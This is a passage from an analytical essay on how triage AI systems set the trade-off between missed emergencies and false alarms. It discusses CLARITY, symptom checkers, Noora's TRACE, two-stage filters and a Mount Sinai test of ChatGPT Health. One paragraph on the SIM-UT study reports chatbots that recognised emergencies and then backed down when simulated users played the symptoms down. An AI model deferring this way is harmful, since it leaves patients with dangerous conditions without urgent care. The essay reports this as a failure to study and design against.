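Nearly three in four of the alerts that the physicians on call see are therefore real emergencies. By comparison, the Californian triage nurses put about eight non-critical patients in the top two levels for every critical one. The studies define a critical patient differently, but the gap is large enough to show how strict CLARITY's setting is. If the same rates held over the whole pilot, there were about 3,900 emergencies and the detector missed about 2,000 of them. These totals are rough, because some patients left the chat early and the physicians labelled the test chats from the text alone.

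### The cost ratio behind the threshold

A threshold of 0.11 on a calibrated score implies that a missed emergency is about eight times as bad as a false alarm (0.89 / 0.11). That is low for emergencies but within the range that the ovarian clinicians gave. The developers' statement about doubling the alerts allows a second estimate. Doubling adds just under 48 alerts per 1,000 dialogues, and its value depends on how many of them are real:

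| Recall after doubling the alerts | Extra emergencies caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6 | 42 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 8 | 40 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 15 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 22 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 29 | 19 | 0.7 |

If recall would rise to 80%, a developer who refuses the extra alerts is treating a missed emergency as less bad than 1.2 false alarms. That would be very hard to defend, especially since the physician's review is meant to stop most false alarms before an ambulance is sent.

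The two estimates cannot both be right. If the scores are calibrated, every patient below the threshold has a risk under 11%, so 48 more alerts would find at most about five more emergencies and recall would stay below 57%. For recall to reach 80%, nearly half of those 48 patients would have to be emergencies, which would mean the scores were far too low.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues publish neither the curve nor a calibration check, and they do not state what recall they had in mind. The only clue is indirect: they report an F1 of 0.59 for the detector. Doubling the alerts would raise F1 to about 0.68 if recall reached 80%, but would leave it unchanged if recall reached only 69%. The team would probably have mentioned an improvement if it had seen one on its own curve, so recall with twice the alerts is probably below 69%, which would make the ratio at least 2.4. This is a guess from thin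 evidence.

The developers also leave out the numbers needed to judge whether more alerts would overwhelm the staff. At the test's error rates, the pilot would have produced about 44 alerts a day. If a review takes ten minutes, that is a little over seven hours of a physician's time, and doubling the alerts would add roughly one more physician's shift. Even if recall rose only to 60%, the extra shift would find about seven more emergencies every day. A platform may not have another physician available this month, but the added work is modest for the number of emergencies it would catch.

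### Figures that do not fit together

Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that the system identified 7.4% of pilot cases as needing urgent intervention, which they note matches emergency department statistics. This is higher than their own test results imply. The number of patients flagged equals the number of emergencies multiplied by recall and divided by precision. With a recall of 0.49 and a precision of 0.72, the detector should flag about 68 patients for every 100 emergencies. If 7% of dialogues are critical, it should flag about 4.8% of all dialogues, and no more than 5.3% even with a false-positive rate of 2%.

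The 7.4% figure has several possible explanations. Emergencies might make up about 11% of dialogues, in which case the detector misses about 56 per 1,000 instead of 36. The false-positive rate in use might be over 4%, more than twice the cap, which would give 40 false alarms per 1,000 and cut precision to 46%. Recall might be about 79% in use, although classifiers tend to do worse in use than in testing. Or the 7.4% might include patients whom the red-flag questionnaire picked up. Having physicians review a random sample of unflagged dialogues would distinguish these cases.

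The recall figure is uncertain because the test chats probably included only 48 to 65 emergencies, judging from the published rates. If there were 48, the 95% range for recall is about 35% to 63%, so the detector might miss 26 to 46 of the 70 emergencies in 1,000 dialogues. The precision estimate uses even fewer cases, perhaps 33 flagged chats, and its 95% range is about 55% to 84%.

### How much the red-flag questions catch

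The developers' strongest argument is that the detector works alongside a questionnaire. If the questionnaire caught half of the 36 emergencies that the detector missed, together they would catch 52 of 70, or 74%. If it caught a tenth, the total would be 38, or 54%. Shaposhnikov and colleagues do not report what share of the missed emergencies the questionnaire catches, what it asks, or how many healthy patients answer yes.

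The low figure is quite possible. Red-flag questions usually cover symptoms such as chest pain and trouble breathing, and the detector already looks for critical words. The questions may therefore identify mostly the same obvious patients, and both checks may miss someone who describes a heart attack as indigestion. If a physician also reviews each yes answer, the workload is higher than the alert count suggests. The developers did not follow patients' outcomes, so the pilot cannot show what happened to those whom neither check caught.

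### Symptom checkers and the cautious choice

Makers of symptom checkers usually say they prioritise recall, also called sensitivity. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (2025) describes the apps' algorithms as generally risk-averse, favouring sensitivity over specificity to avoid missing emergencies. Ashour and El-Banna reach the same judgement in their 2026 review. The 2025 paper adds that systematic reviews have found no evidence that this caution harms patient safety. But those reviews mostly cover studies of the apps' own users, so they would not detect harm to other patients in a crowded emergency department.

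Triage advice can be cautious in real use. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied the German company Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private hospital network. The checker advised 16.7% of the about 16,000 users who completed an assessment to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. This was more than twice the share that CLARITY flagged, even though CUF's researchers had told participants not to use the tool in an emergency. The two groups of patients may differ, however.

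Caution does not guarantee high recall. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies. On average, symptom checkers gave the right advice for 74.5% of emergencies and 42.1% of cases that needed no more than self-care. They were too cautious with minor problems and still missed about a quarter of emergencies, so changing the threshold alone would not fix both problems. Accuracy for individual apps ranged from 11.5% to 90%. Most of the studies used tidy invented cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

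Some apps may also have become less cautious. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) tested 22 apps on the same 45 written cases as a 2015 study. Symptom checkers made 2.82 over-triage errors for each under-triage error in 2015, but only 1.11 in 2020, when they missed more than 40% of the emergencies. Median accuracy barely changed (59.1% in 2015 and 55.8% in 2020), so developers seem to have exchanged over-triage errors for under-triage errors. The tests can't show whether they did so deliberately.

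### What users do with cautious advice

A symptom checker only advises, and many users ignore it. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares two versions of a triage tool by asking users what they intended to do next:

| Advice | Intended to follow it, older questionnaire | Intended to follow it, newer version with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |
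| Go to an emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Care for yourself | 61.9% | 85.4% |

Only 5.9% of users of the older tool and 31.2% of users of the newer one answered the question, so the percentages may be well off. Among those who answered, people given the most urgent advice were the least likely to follow it. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more emergencies gains little if three-quarters of the people flagged don't follow the advice.

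In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 600 people who had no medical training. Participants read a description of a real patient's symptoms, judged how urgent the case was, and then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT. Of the 301 who saw Ada's advice, 73% kept their first judgement, 16% chose something less urgent and 11% something more urgent. The share of correct judgements rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, mostly because people recognised more of the cases that needed only self-care. When participants were wrong at first and Ada was right, only 37% switched to the right answer. The researchers concluded that false alarms were the main worry, since people who felt unsure tended to choose to see a doctor anyway.

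The CUF study also tracked what 721 participants did next, using hospital records or email. Of the 96 who had planned an emergency visit, 37 (38.5%) chose less urgent care after using the tool. That figure appears in the paper's abstract and on Ada's sales page. But 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one, so emergency use rose from 13.4% planned to 21.2% actual. Cotte and colleagues still describe emergency visits as reduced in their discussion. The study had no control group, and some people's illness will have worsened over the following two weeks, so the tool may have caused only part of the change in either direction.

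Physicians judged 32 of the 39 emergency visits that followed the tool's emergency advice (82%) to be appropriate. This figure covers only people who took the advice and went, so it is not the tool's precision. The physicians also counted a visit as appropriate if the patient had tests or treatment that only the emergency department could provide. In total, they judged 95 emergency visits appropriate. If the 39 include every visit that followed emergency advice, the tool had recommended something less urgent before the other 63, which the 82% leaves out. The tool was not necessarily wrong each time, because some of those patients will have got worse in the meantime and others went on a Sunday, when CUF's clinics were closed.

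### Who pays for each error

CLARITY's false alarms take up the time of physicians the platform has to find. Its missed emergencies mainly affect patients and the hospitals that treat them later, and the platform may never hear of them. For a symptom checker with no clinicians behind it, false alarms burden users, emergency departments and insurers, while a missed heart attack may expose the company to complaints, lawsuits or news coverage. Each developer has chosen to make fewer of the errors that affect it most. Self-interest may not have determined either threshold, but it predicts both choices better than medical considerations do.

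The law adds to the pressure on app makers to choose high recall. A patient harmed because an app wrongly told them to stay at home can sue over the injury, whereas someone sent to hospital unnecessarily has usually lost only time and money. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and compensates people for death and personal injury, but an unnecessary trip to hospital counts as neither. A company that fears such claims has good reason to lower its threshold for recommending emergency care, whatever the effect on local emergency departments.

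Both groups can cite trust as a reason for their choice. Shaposhnikov and colleagues want physicians to believe the alerts, and app makers want the public to believe that the app will not miss something serious. But an app can also lose credibility by sending too many people to hospital.

The effect of commercial interest is harder to judge, because it can push a threshold either way. CLARITY's platform presumably earns money from consultations that patients book after the chat, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that about a third of patients did so. Patients sent to an ambulance do not book. But doubling the alerts would redirect only another 48 patients per 1,000, of whom perhaps 15 would have booked. That is under 5% of the more than 300 bookings per 1,000 patients, so lost bookings are an unlikely reason for the strict threshold.

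Ada has stronger incentives on both sides. On its *Care utilization* page, Ada offers to get patients to the right place "at the right cost" and quotes the 38.5%. Insurers and public health systems want fewer emergency visits, which favours a higher threshold, while fear of a missed emergency favours a lower one. A private network such as CUF may earn money from the additional visits. Most of the CUF study's main authors work for Ada or CUF, although a statistician at CUF reviewed the analysis independently of Ada.

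### How the headline metric moves the threshold

Some teams may choose an operating point to improve the score they hope to publish. CLARITY's developers report F1 for most of its components. At an F1 of 0.59, flagging another group of patients improves the score only if more than about 29% of them are emergencies, which amounts to treating a missed emergency as 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Clinical stakeholders set CLARITY's threshold through the false-positive cap, but a team that looked only at F1 would also have chosen a strict one.

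The usual test for symptom checkers pushes developers the other way. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) explains that most studies have followed the 2015 study's method, using 15 emergencies, 15 cases for a doctor and 15 for self-care, and have reported the share of cases solved correctly. Suppose an app only separates emergencies from everything else, and a company tunes it to score well on this test. Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a false alarm equally, and one case in three is an emergency, so the best rule flags only patients whose symptoms are at least twice as common among emergencies as among other cases.

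Perhaps one in 50 real users has an emergency, so the odds before any answers are 1 to 49. Symptoms that are twice as common among emergencies as among other cases raise the odds to 2 to 49, a risk of about 4%. The app would flag everyone above that risk, which treats a missed emergency as about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would be ten times the one that F1 implies for CLARITY, and the company would have built a cautious product without ever discussing how bad a missed emergency is.

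Kopka and Feufel recommend test cases that match the mix of problems real users have. They also ask researchers to report accuracy for each level of urgency, the safety of the advice and the tendency to over-triage. A buyer could see the operating point from those figures, but not from a single accuracy figure.

### Revenue from faster flow

Hospitals that buy triage AI have a financial interest too. In a 2026 economic study, Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and the 180 days after three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system adopted the software that recommends a triage level to the nurse. Visits rose by 9.6%, revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes.

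The profit from the extra revenue depends on how costs are counted. Levin and colleagues first counted them as a hospital manager would. They treated 70% of costs as fixed, because a department has to staff its beds whether or not patients come, and another 10% as labour that depends on the total hours of care. Costs then rose by only $2.9 million, and the operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by $12.6 million. When they instead assigned every visit the same average cost, as is common in public policy, the margin rose by only $0.9 million. For a crowded department that becomes 5% more efficient, the software would pay for itself at up to $66.02 per visit with the first method and $4.69 with the second.

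The $12.6 million is probably too high an estimate of what the software earned. The calculation includes the whole 9.6% rise in visits, but the original study attributed a 5% shorter stay to the software after adjusting for other changes. In Levin and colleagues' own model, a 5% gain in patient flow is worth about $5.6 million to the manager. Part of even that gain may have other causes, because the study compared two periods without a control group.

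Danaher Corporation, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the software, paid for the study. Four of the eight authors work or worked for Danaher companies, and two of them are entitled to royalties from the technology. Two other authors report research funding from another Danaher subsidiary. Levin and colleagues disclose all this. They have also published their model, so a hospital can replace their assumptions with its own figures.

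The money came from rating more patients as less urgent. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5, whom staff can treat quickly without a bed, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The share at levels 1 and 2 fell slightly, from 27.3% to 24.9%. A hospital that profits from this has a reason to prefer software that rates people as less urgent, and such software is more likely to miss emergencies.

The evidence so far does not show that this happened at Yale. According to Cotte and colleagues' summary, the original study reported that detection of critical illness rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so the departments seem to have found more of the sickest patients while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent, as a better curve would allow. Most of the movement was between level 3 and the levels below it, which have their own thresholds. The financial pressure therefore falls mainly on those lower thresholds,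 where a mistake can send someone with an unrecognised stroke to the fast-track area. A hospital can watch for such mistakes by counting how many patients at levels 4 and 5 go on to need intensive care.

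## Catching more emergencies without more alerts

A service without the staff to handle more alerts can still miss fewer emergencies. It can use a better classifier, add a second check after a lenient first stage, ask more questions in uncertain cases, or have a nurse decide using the software's estimate. These methods require money, staff time or patience from patients instead of more alerts. Each extra emergency caught is also an alert, so the total stays level only if false alarms fall by the same number. At point B, catching 20 more emergencies with the same 650 alerts means cutting false alarms from 490 to 470.

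### Replacing a model's verdict with written rules

Noora Health, a non-profit, trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, then answers their questions on WhatsApp. Its nurses handle more than 50,000 medical queries a month and have to spot those that need immediate in-person care. The messages are short, mix languages and often leave out important facts. A fever, for example, is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child.

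Noora's first triage system gave a language model the message and a list of danger signs, and the model decided whether it was an emergency. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe its replacement, TRACE, which went live in June 2026 and works in three steps:

1. A language model translates the message into English.
2. A language model picks out the symptoms, using a vocabulary in which clinicians matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 standard symptoms. It also notes context, such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
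3. A fixed set of rules, written by clinicians, decides whether those symptoms are an emergency for that patient.

The clinicians started with 231 rules. Of these, 141 apply to a symptom, such as a seizure, whatever the context. The other 90 apply to a symptom only in a certain context. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first, and burning urination is an emergency only with a fever.

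The team tested the systems on 427 real queries, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. Recall rose from 0.565 to 0.810 and F1 from 0.606 to 0.702. Precision, calculated as F1 × *r* / (2*r* − F1), where *r* is recall, fell from 65% to 62%. The counts below are also calculated from the published rates. The middle column shows a version in which the model still made the decision but had the clinicians' rules in its prompt.

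| | First system | Rules in the prompt | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 56.5% | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Precision | 65.4% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Emergencies caught, of 147 | 83 | 123 | 119 |
| False alarms, of 280 non-emergencies | 44 | 87 | 73 |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 31% | 26% |
| All alerts | 127 | 210 | 192 |

TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the first system and raised 29 more false alarms. That is a good trade-off, but TRACE also produced 50% more alerts.

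Recall and the false-positive rate both rose, as they would at a more lenient operating point on the old curve. Jagga and colleagues publish only one point for each system, so separating the effect of a more lenient operating point from that of a better curve requires an assumption. Suppose the first system's underlying scores were normally distributed, with the same spread for emergencies and non-emergencies. Since it caught 56.5% of emergencies at a false-positive rate of 16%, it would catch about 70% at 26%, or 103 of the 147. TRACE caught 119. By this rough estimate, 20 of the 36 extra emergencies came from a more lenient operating point and 16 from a better curve. The 95% range for TRACE's recall (74% to 87%) is above 70%, so the curve probably did improve.

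Most of the gain came from writing what the clinicians knew into the prompt as rules, which raised recall to 84% with no other change to the system. Taking the decision away from the model then missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, a difference small enough to be chance. On these counts, a service that would accept more than 3.5 false alarms to catch another emergency should keep the rules in the prompt.

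Noora preferred TRACE because staff can trace each mistake to a step and fix it. The rules missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians could widen that rule. In another case, a woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs. The model recorded this as the mother having trouble breathing, which set off a false alarm.

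Clinicians have added 48 rules since launch, and they can add more without a full re-evaluation. This makes corrections fast, but each rule that defines a new kind of emergency can only add alerts. Dozens of sensible additions could therefore move the operating point substantially without anyone deciding to move it.

Structured designs do not always do better. Heerschap and colleagues found that a structured tool, which combined a statistical model with fixed questions, under-triaged more patients than a tool that relied on a language model's judgement. The two tools ran on different language models, which may explain part of the gap.

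### How Noora counted errors in live use

TRACE has triaged 152,421 live queries and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged cases as over-escalated, which implies about 5,080 false alarms and a precision of 82%.

This is much better than the 62% precision in the test, even though live queries probably include a smaller share of emergencies, which would normally lower precision. The flagged share is also surprisingly small, because at the test's false-positive rate of 26%, the system would flag about a quarter of live queries even if none were emergencies. Many live queries must therefore be easier to clear than the test queries.

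Nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked, so the 17.8% is best read as a minimum. Jagga and colleagues note that nurses under time pressure can make mistakes or depart from the protocol when they correct the system. The researchers are setting up a process to check these corrections. If precision in live use had matched the 62% measured in testing, there would have been about 10,800 false alarms.

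The evidence on missed emergencies also depends on nurses' reports. Nurses answer the unflagged messages too, so they are much more likely to notice a miss than a self-service app is. Jagga and colleagues report that nurses did not flag more missed emergencies than before, but give no count. Based on the test results, misses should have fallen from 43.5% of emergencies to 19%. Either the live improvement was smaller, or nurses report too few misses for the change to show. The team plans a randomized trial of the whole WhatsApp service to measure its effects on patients.

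Noora tuned its first system for recall, because missed emergencies do more harm than false alarms, and replaced it partly because it raised too many of them. Yet in the later test, the first system had the lowest recall and the highest precision of the four versions. The clinicians' definition of an emergency may have changed since they wrote the list of danger signs, or the tuning may not have carried over to new messages. A buyer told that a product is "tuned for recall" should ask for its recall on recent cases.

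### Putting a check behind a lenient first stage

A service can also keep its classifier, lower the threshold and filter the alerts before they reach staff. Suppose the first stage runs at point A, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A second check then looks only at the flagged cases, and keeps 90% of the emergencies and 10% of the false alarms. The combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. For the example service's 10,000 contacts:

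| | Point B | Point A | Point A, then the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Emergencies caught | 160 | 190 | 171 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,960 | 196 |
| Alerts that reach staff | 650 | 2,150 | 367 |
| Precision | 25% | 9% | 47% |

Compared with point B, the combination catches 11 more emergencies with 283 fewer alerts. But the second stage has to check 2,150 cases. If the same clinicians do this, they have as much work as at point A, so the method helps only when the check takes much less work than a full review. The check could be a few extra questions, a home blood pressure reading or a second model. It cannot recover the 10 emergencies that the first stage missed.

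The real result will usually be worse than 86% and 2%, because the two stages tend to make the same mistakes. False alarms that pass the first stage are the ones that look most like emergencies, such as heartburn described as crushing chest pain, so the check is likely to pass them too. The check is also likely to discard a heart attack that barely passed the lenient threshold because the patient called it indigestion.

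In the worst case, the check uses the same information in the same way as the first stage. Filtering the alerts is then the same as raising the threshold, and the service stays on its original curve. At a false-positive rate of 2%, that curve gives a recall of about 58% (on a straight line between C and B). The combined recall would be between 58% and 86%, depending on how much new information the check adds. The rapid electrocardiogram in the Californian emergency departments adds information because a heart tracing does not depend on how the patient describes the pain.

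A team should measure the check on cases that the first stage has flagged. If the check clears 90% of non-emergencies in a general test set, many of those will be easy cases that the first stage would never flag.

### CLARITY's planned filter

Shaposhnikov and colleagues are building a system of this kind for CLARITY, whose detector now catches about half of emergencies. They plan to lower the detector's threshold from 0.11 to 0.05 and then send each flagged chat to a language model three times, with a different prompt each time. The system will send an alert if the model classifies the chat as an emergency at least twice.

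If each answer were right 80% of the time and the three were independent, a majority vote would keep 90% of emergencies (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2) and 10% of false alarms, the figures in the example above. If the three answers were always the same, the vote would keep 80% of emergencies and 20% of false alarms, the same as asking once. The same model's answers to three prompts about the same chat will probably share many errors. The detector also already uses a language model's yes-or-no opinion as an input, so the vote would partly repeat the first stage's judgement.

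The benefit could still be large. If the threshold of 0.05 catches 80% of emergencies and the vote works as well as three independent answers, overall recall would be 72%. The false-positive rate would stay within the 2% cap as long as the first stage flagged no more than about 20% of non-emergencies. In 1,000 dialogues, the system would catch about 50 of the 70 emergencies instead of 34. Physicians would see up to 69 alerts instead of 47, because the system would catch more emergencies and could raise a few more false alarms within the cap.

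Shaposhnikov and colleagues have not published results for the filter. They plan to audit all changes on the same small set of labelled chats, so they will need new cases for the final test.

### Clinicians who call back

A clinician can also do the check by phoning the patient, which is partly how NHS 111 works. The clinician can hear whether the patient is out of breath and ask about anything that seems odd, so their errors should overlap less with the software's.

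The available figures mostly describe how much work clinicians save. *Over 170,000 Emergency Visits Diverted by Triage Service* (Yesil, 2026) describes a free nurse-led phone line that has taken more than a million calls, but a count of diverted visits does not show how many of those callers needed emergency care. Ashour and colleagues report that assessing emergency patients remotely cut the time to clinical assessment by 15% to 40% and the share of patients who left without being seen by 2 to 8 percentage points. A service that wants to follow a lenient threshold with a clinician call-back also needs to know what share of emergencies the clinicians wrongly clear, which it can estimate by following up a random sample of the patients they cleared.

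### A middle zone for uncertain cases

With a single threshold, the service must either flag or clear every patient. With two, it can flag patients who score above the upper one, clear those who score below the lower one, and ask the rest more questions or pass them to a nurse.

The example service could use the thresholds of points B and A. The classifier would then flag 650 contacts immediately, including 160 emergencies, and leave 1,500 between the two thresholds, including 30 emergencies. If follow-up questions identify 90% of those 30 and wrongly flag 10% of the others, the service would catch 27 more emergencies and add 147 false alarms, or about 5.4 for each extra emergency. Moving to point A without follow-up questions would add 49 false alarms for each extra emergency. The service would need to do about 50 follow-ups a day.

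Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. Decision models give a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing free text. The best models triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of the real cases, which is too low to replace that algorithm.

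The models did better at detecting emergencies early. The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 using only the user's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions. With a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would continue with the full assessment.

The 5% margin would offer little protection if it were a share of all users, because a model that cleared everybody could stay within it. The margin needs to apply to each group separately, so that the model clears at most 5% of emergencies and flags at most 5% of non-emergencies. The published figures fit limits set this way. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 lets the model clear or flag about 53% of users within those two limits.

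Applied to the example service, such a model would do the following:

| | Emergencies (200) | Non-emergencies (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged immediately | 96 | 490 |
| Cleared immediately | 10 | 4,694 |
| Undecided | 94 | 4,616 |

About 2% of the undecided group are emergencies, the same as in the service as a whole, so these people still need the full assessment as much as they did at the start. The model saves time for the rest but misses 10 emergencies. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten symptom assessments, with an error margin that suits each setting. The results also call for caution because the model was compared with an existing algorithm, and a model that agrees with that algorithm may repeat its mistakes.

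The size of the middle zone matters too. A study by You and colleagues tested whether models could recognise conversations in which the need for emergency care depended on missing information. One decision model identified 86% of them, but it also put 61 of 134 non-emergencies in this group. Almost half of the people without an emergency would therefore have to answer more questions. This is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary hospital visit, and some services have time to ask more. CLARITY's consultations lasted 2 minutes 13 seconds on average in its first pilot, and 31% of users said that it asked too few questions.

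Asking more questions can also cause a system to miss emergencies it has already recognised. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical triage chatbots with simulated users over more than 5,000 conversation turns, reports that the chatbots first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children, but backed down when users played the symptoms down, for example by saying the bleeding had nearly stopped or worrying about a wasted trip. A safer design lets later answers raise the urgency automatically, but once the patient has reported a red flag, only a clinician can lower it.

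### Models that are confident and wrong

A middle zone works only if the model's confidence is low on most of the cases it gets wrong. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested two decision models whose probabilities were accurate on average, with a calibration error of under 3 percentage points. But when one of them judged whether a cancer had invaded bone, it gave its answers an average probability of 84.5% and was right only half the time. It misread the reports in a consistent way, so its confidence stayed high. A service that handed over only low-confidence cases would have accepted many of these errors.

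A model can also be well calibrated on average and still miss many emergencies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a small model with a calibration error of 2.5 points on triage cases. It answered no for 85% of the cases and missed two-thirds of the patients at level 1, the most urgent.

The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether a patient required "immediate care", larger models also answered yes for some patients who were urgent but stable. A different wording eliminated these answers and raised accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points. Changing the wording therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold, and a service that edits the question needs to measure both error rates again. It should also check a random sample of confident answers for each major condition, since an average over all cases can hide a consistent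 error on one of them.

### Support for a nurse who keeps the decision

Taylor and colleagues compared triage at Yale New Haven before and after the introduction of the triage software, which leaves the final decision to the nurse. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with the tool. It rates the evidence as level 2, or "good".

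The detection rates and the shares of patients rated urgent give an approximate operating point for each period, if both refer to levels 1 and 2 and 3% of visits are critical, as in the Californian data. For 10,000 visits:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 300 | 300 |
| Critical patients caught | 236 | 249 |
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 2,730 | 2,490 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 10.0% |
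| False-positive rate | 25.7% | 23.1% |

Recall rose and the false-positive rate fell, which is stronger evidence of a better curve than Noora's results, where both rates rose.

But the fall in the false-positive rate may have little to do with triage. Visits rose by 9.6% between the two periods. If all the extra patients had minor problems and nurses rated everyone else as before, the share at levels 1 and 2 would have fallen from 27.3% to 24.9%, and it did. The number of patients at those levels therefore stayed about the same. The rise in recall is harder to explain this way, because extra patients with minor problems do not change the share of critical patients whom nurses catch. The departments seem to have found about 4% more of their critical patients with about the same number of urgent ratings.

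The study had no control group, so changes in training, staffing or the kinds of illness could explain part of the improvement. The triage level may also affect the outcome. Doctors might be more likely to send a patient to intensive care after a nurse has rated them level 2, which would make the rating look right. Introducing the software in different departments at different times, in random order, would separate its effect from most other changes.

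Other hospitals may not get the same result. Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies of AI models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.874. They estimate that it could range from about 0.80 to 0.92 in a new setting.

The benefit also depends on the nurse continuing to judge patients independently. She can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the software cannot. If she accepts every recommendation, recall falls to what the software achieves alone, and if she ignores them all, the software adds no benefit. A department can check this by asking nurses to record their own triage level before they see the recommendation, at least for a sample of patients, and then counting how often the nurse and the software were each right when they disagreed.

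## Chatbots whose threshold is not stated

A hospital that buys a triage classifier can look at its scores and change its threshold, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain sees only advice. The chatbot still has an operating point. Across many conversations, its recall is the share of people with emergencies whom it tells to go to hospital, and its false-positive rate is the share of people without emergencies whom it tells to go. Often nobody chose these rates, which result from the model's training, the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, and the way the user words the question.

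### Finding the cost ratio behind the advice

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) infer a chatbot's cost ratio from its answers to two questions about each patient. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot, and a third was an intern there.) The first question describes the patient and asks for the probability that they need emergency care now, without mentioning costs or consequences. The second repeats the description and asks whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately, yes or no. The researchers ask it in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. One case is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and feels fine.

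After several hundred cases, the pairs of answers show where the model switches from no to yes. Suppose it answers no for nearly everyone to whom it gives a probability below 15%, and yes for nearly everyone above 20%. The switch comes at about one in six, which the threshold formula converts to a cost ratio of 5. Models aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers fit a logistic curve to the answers:

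chance of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bp*)),

where *p* is the model's own probability. The break-even point is −*a*/*b*, where yes and no are equally likely. If *a* is −6 and *b* is 36, the break-even is again one in six. A single ratio for each model and prompt generally reproduced between 80% and 100% of the decisions.

The fitted ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model refers everyone it gives at least a 30% chance of an emergency, but only 5% of the patients it puts at 30% are having one. Its fitted ratio is 2.3 (0.7 / 0.3), but among those patients it accepts 19 false alarms for each emergency it catches. Most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated. A service therefore still has to count errors on cases with known answers to find its real operating point.

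### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants changed details such as whether someone had played down the symptoms or whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

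The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had already set the correct level for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

| Physicians' level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | n/a | 65% |
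| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | n/a |
| Either of two neighbouring levels | 480 | 96% | 1% | 3% |

The two results that drew attention were that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), led with the under-triage figure.

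The 65% refers to patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health told most of them to see a doctor and very rarely told them to go to hospital, so the figure is not a rate of unnecessary hospital visits. The table implies about 50 unnecessary referrals to an emergency department, 35 from level C and 15 from the borderline cases. That is 10% of the 512 responses about patients who clearly didn't need one. ChatGPT Health also over-triaged far fewer non-urgent cases when it had measurements, 34% compared with 95% without them.

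### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, which described two illnesses. One patient was having an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged them as follows:

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
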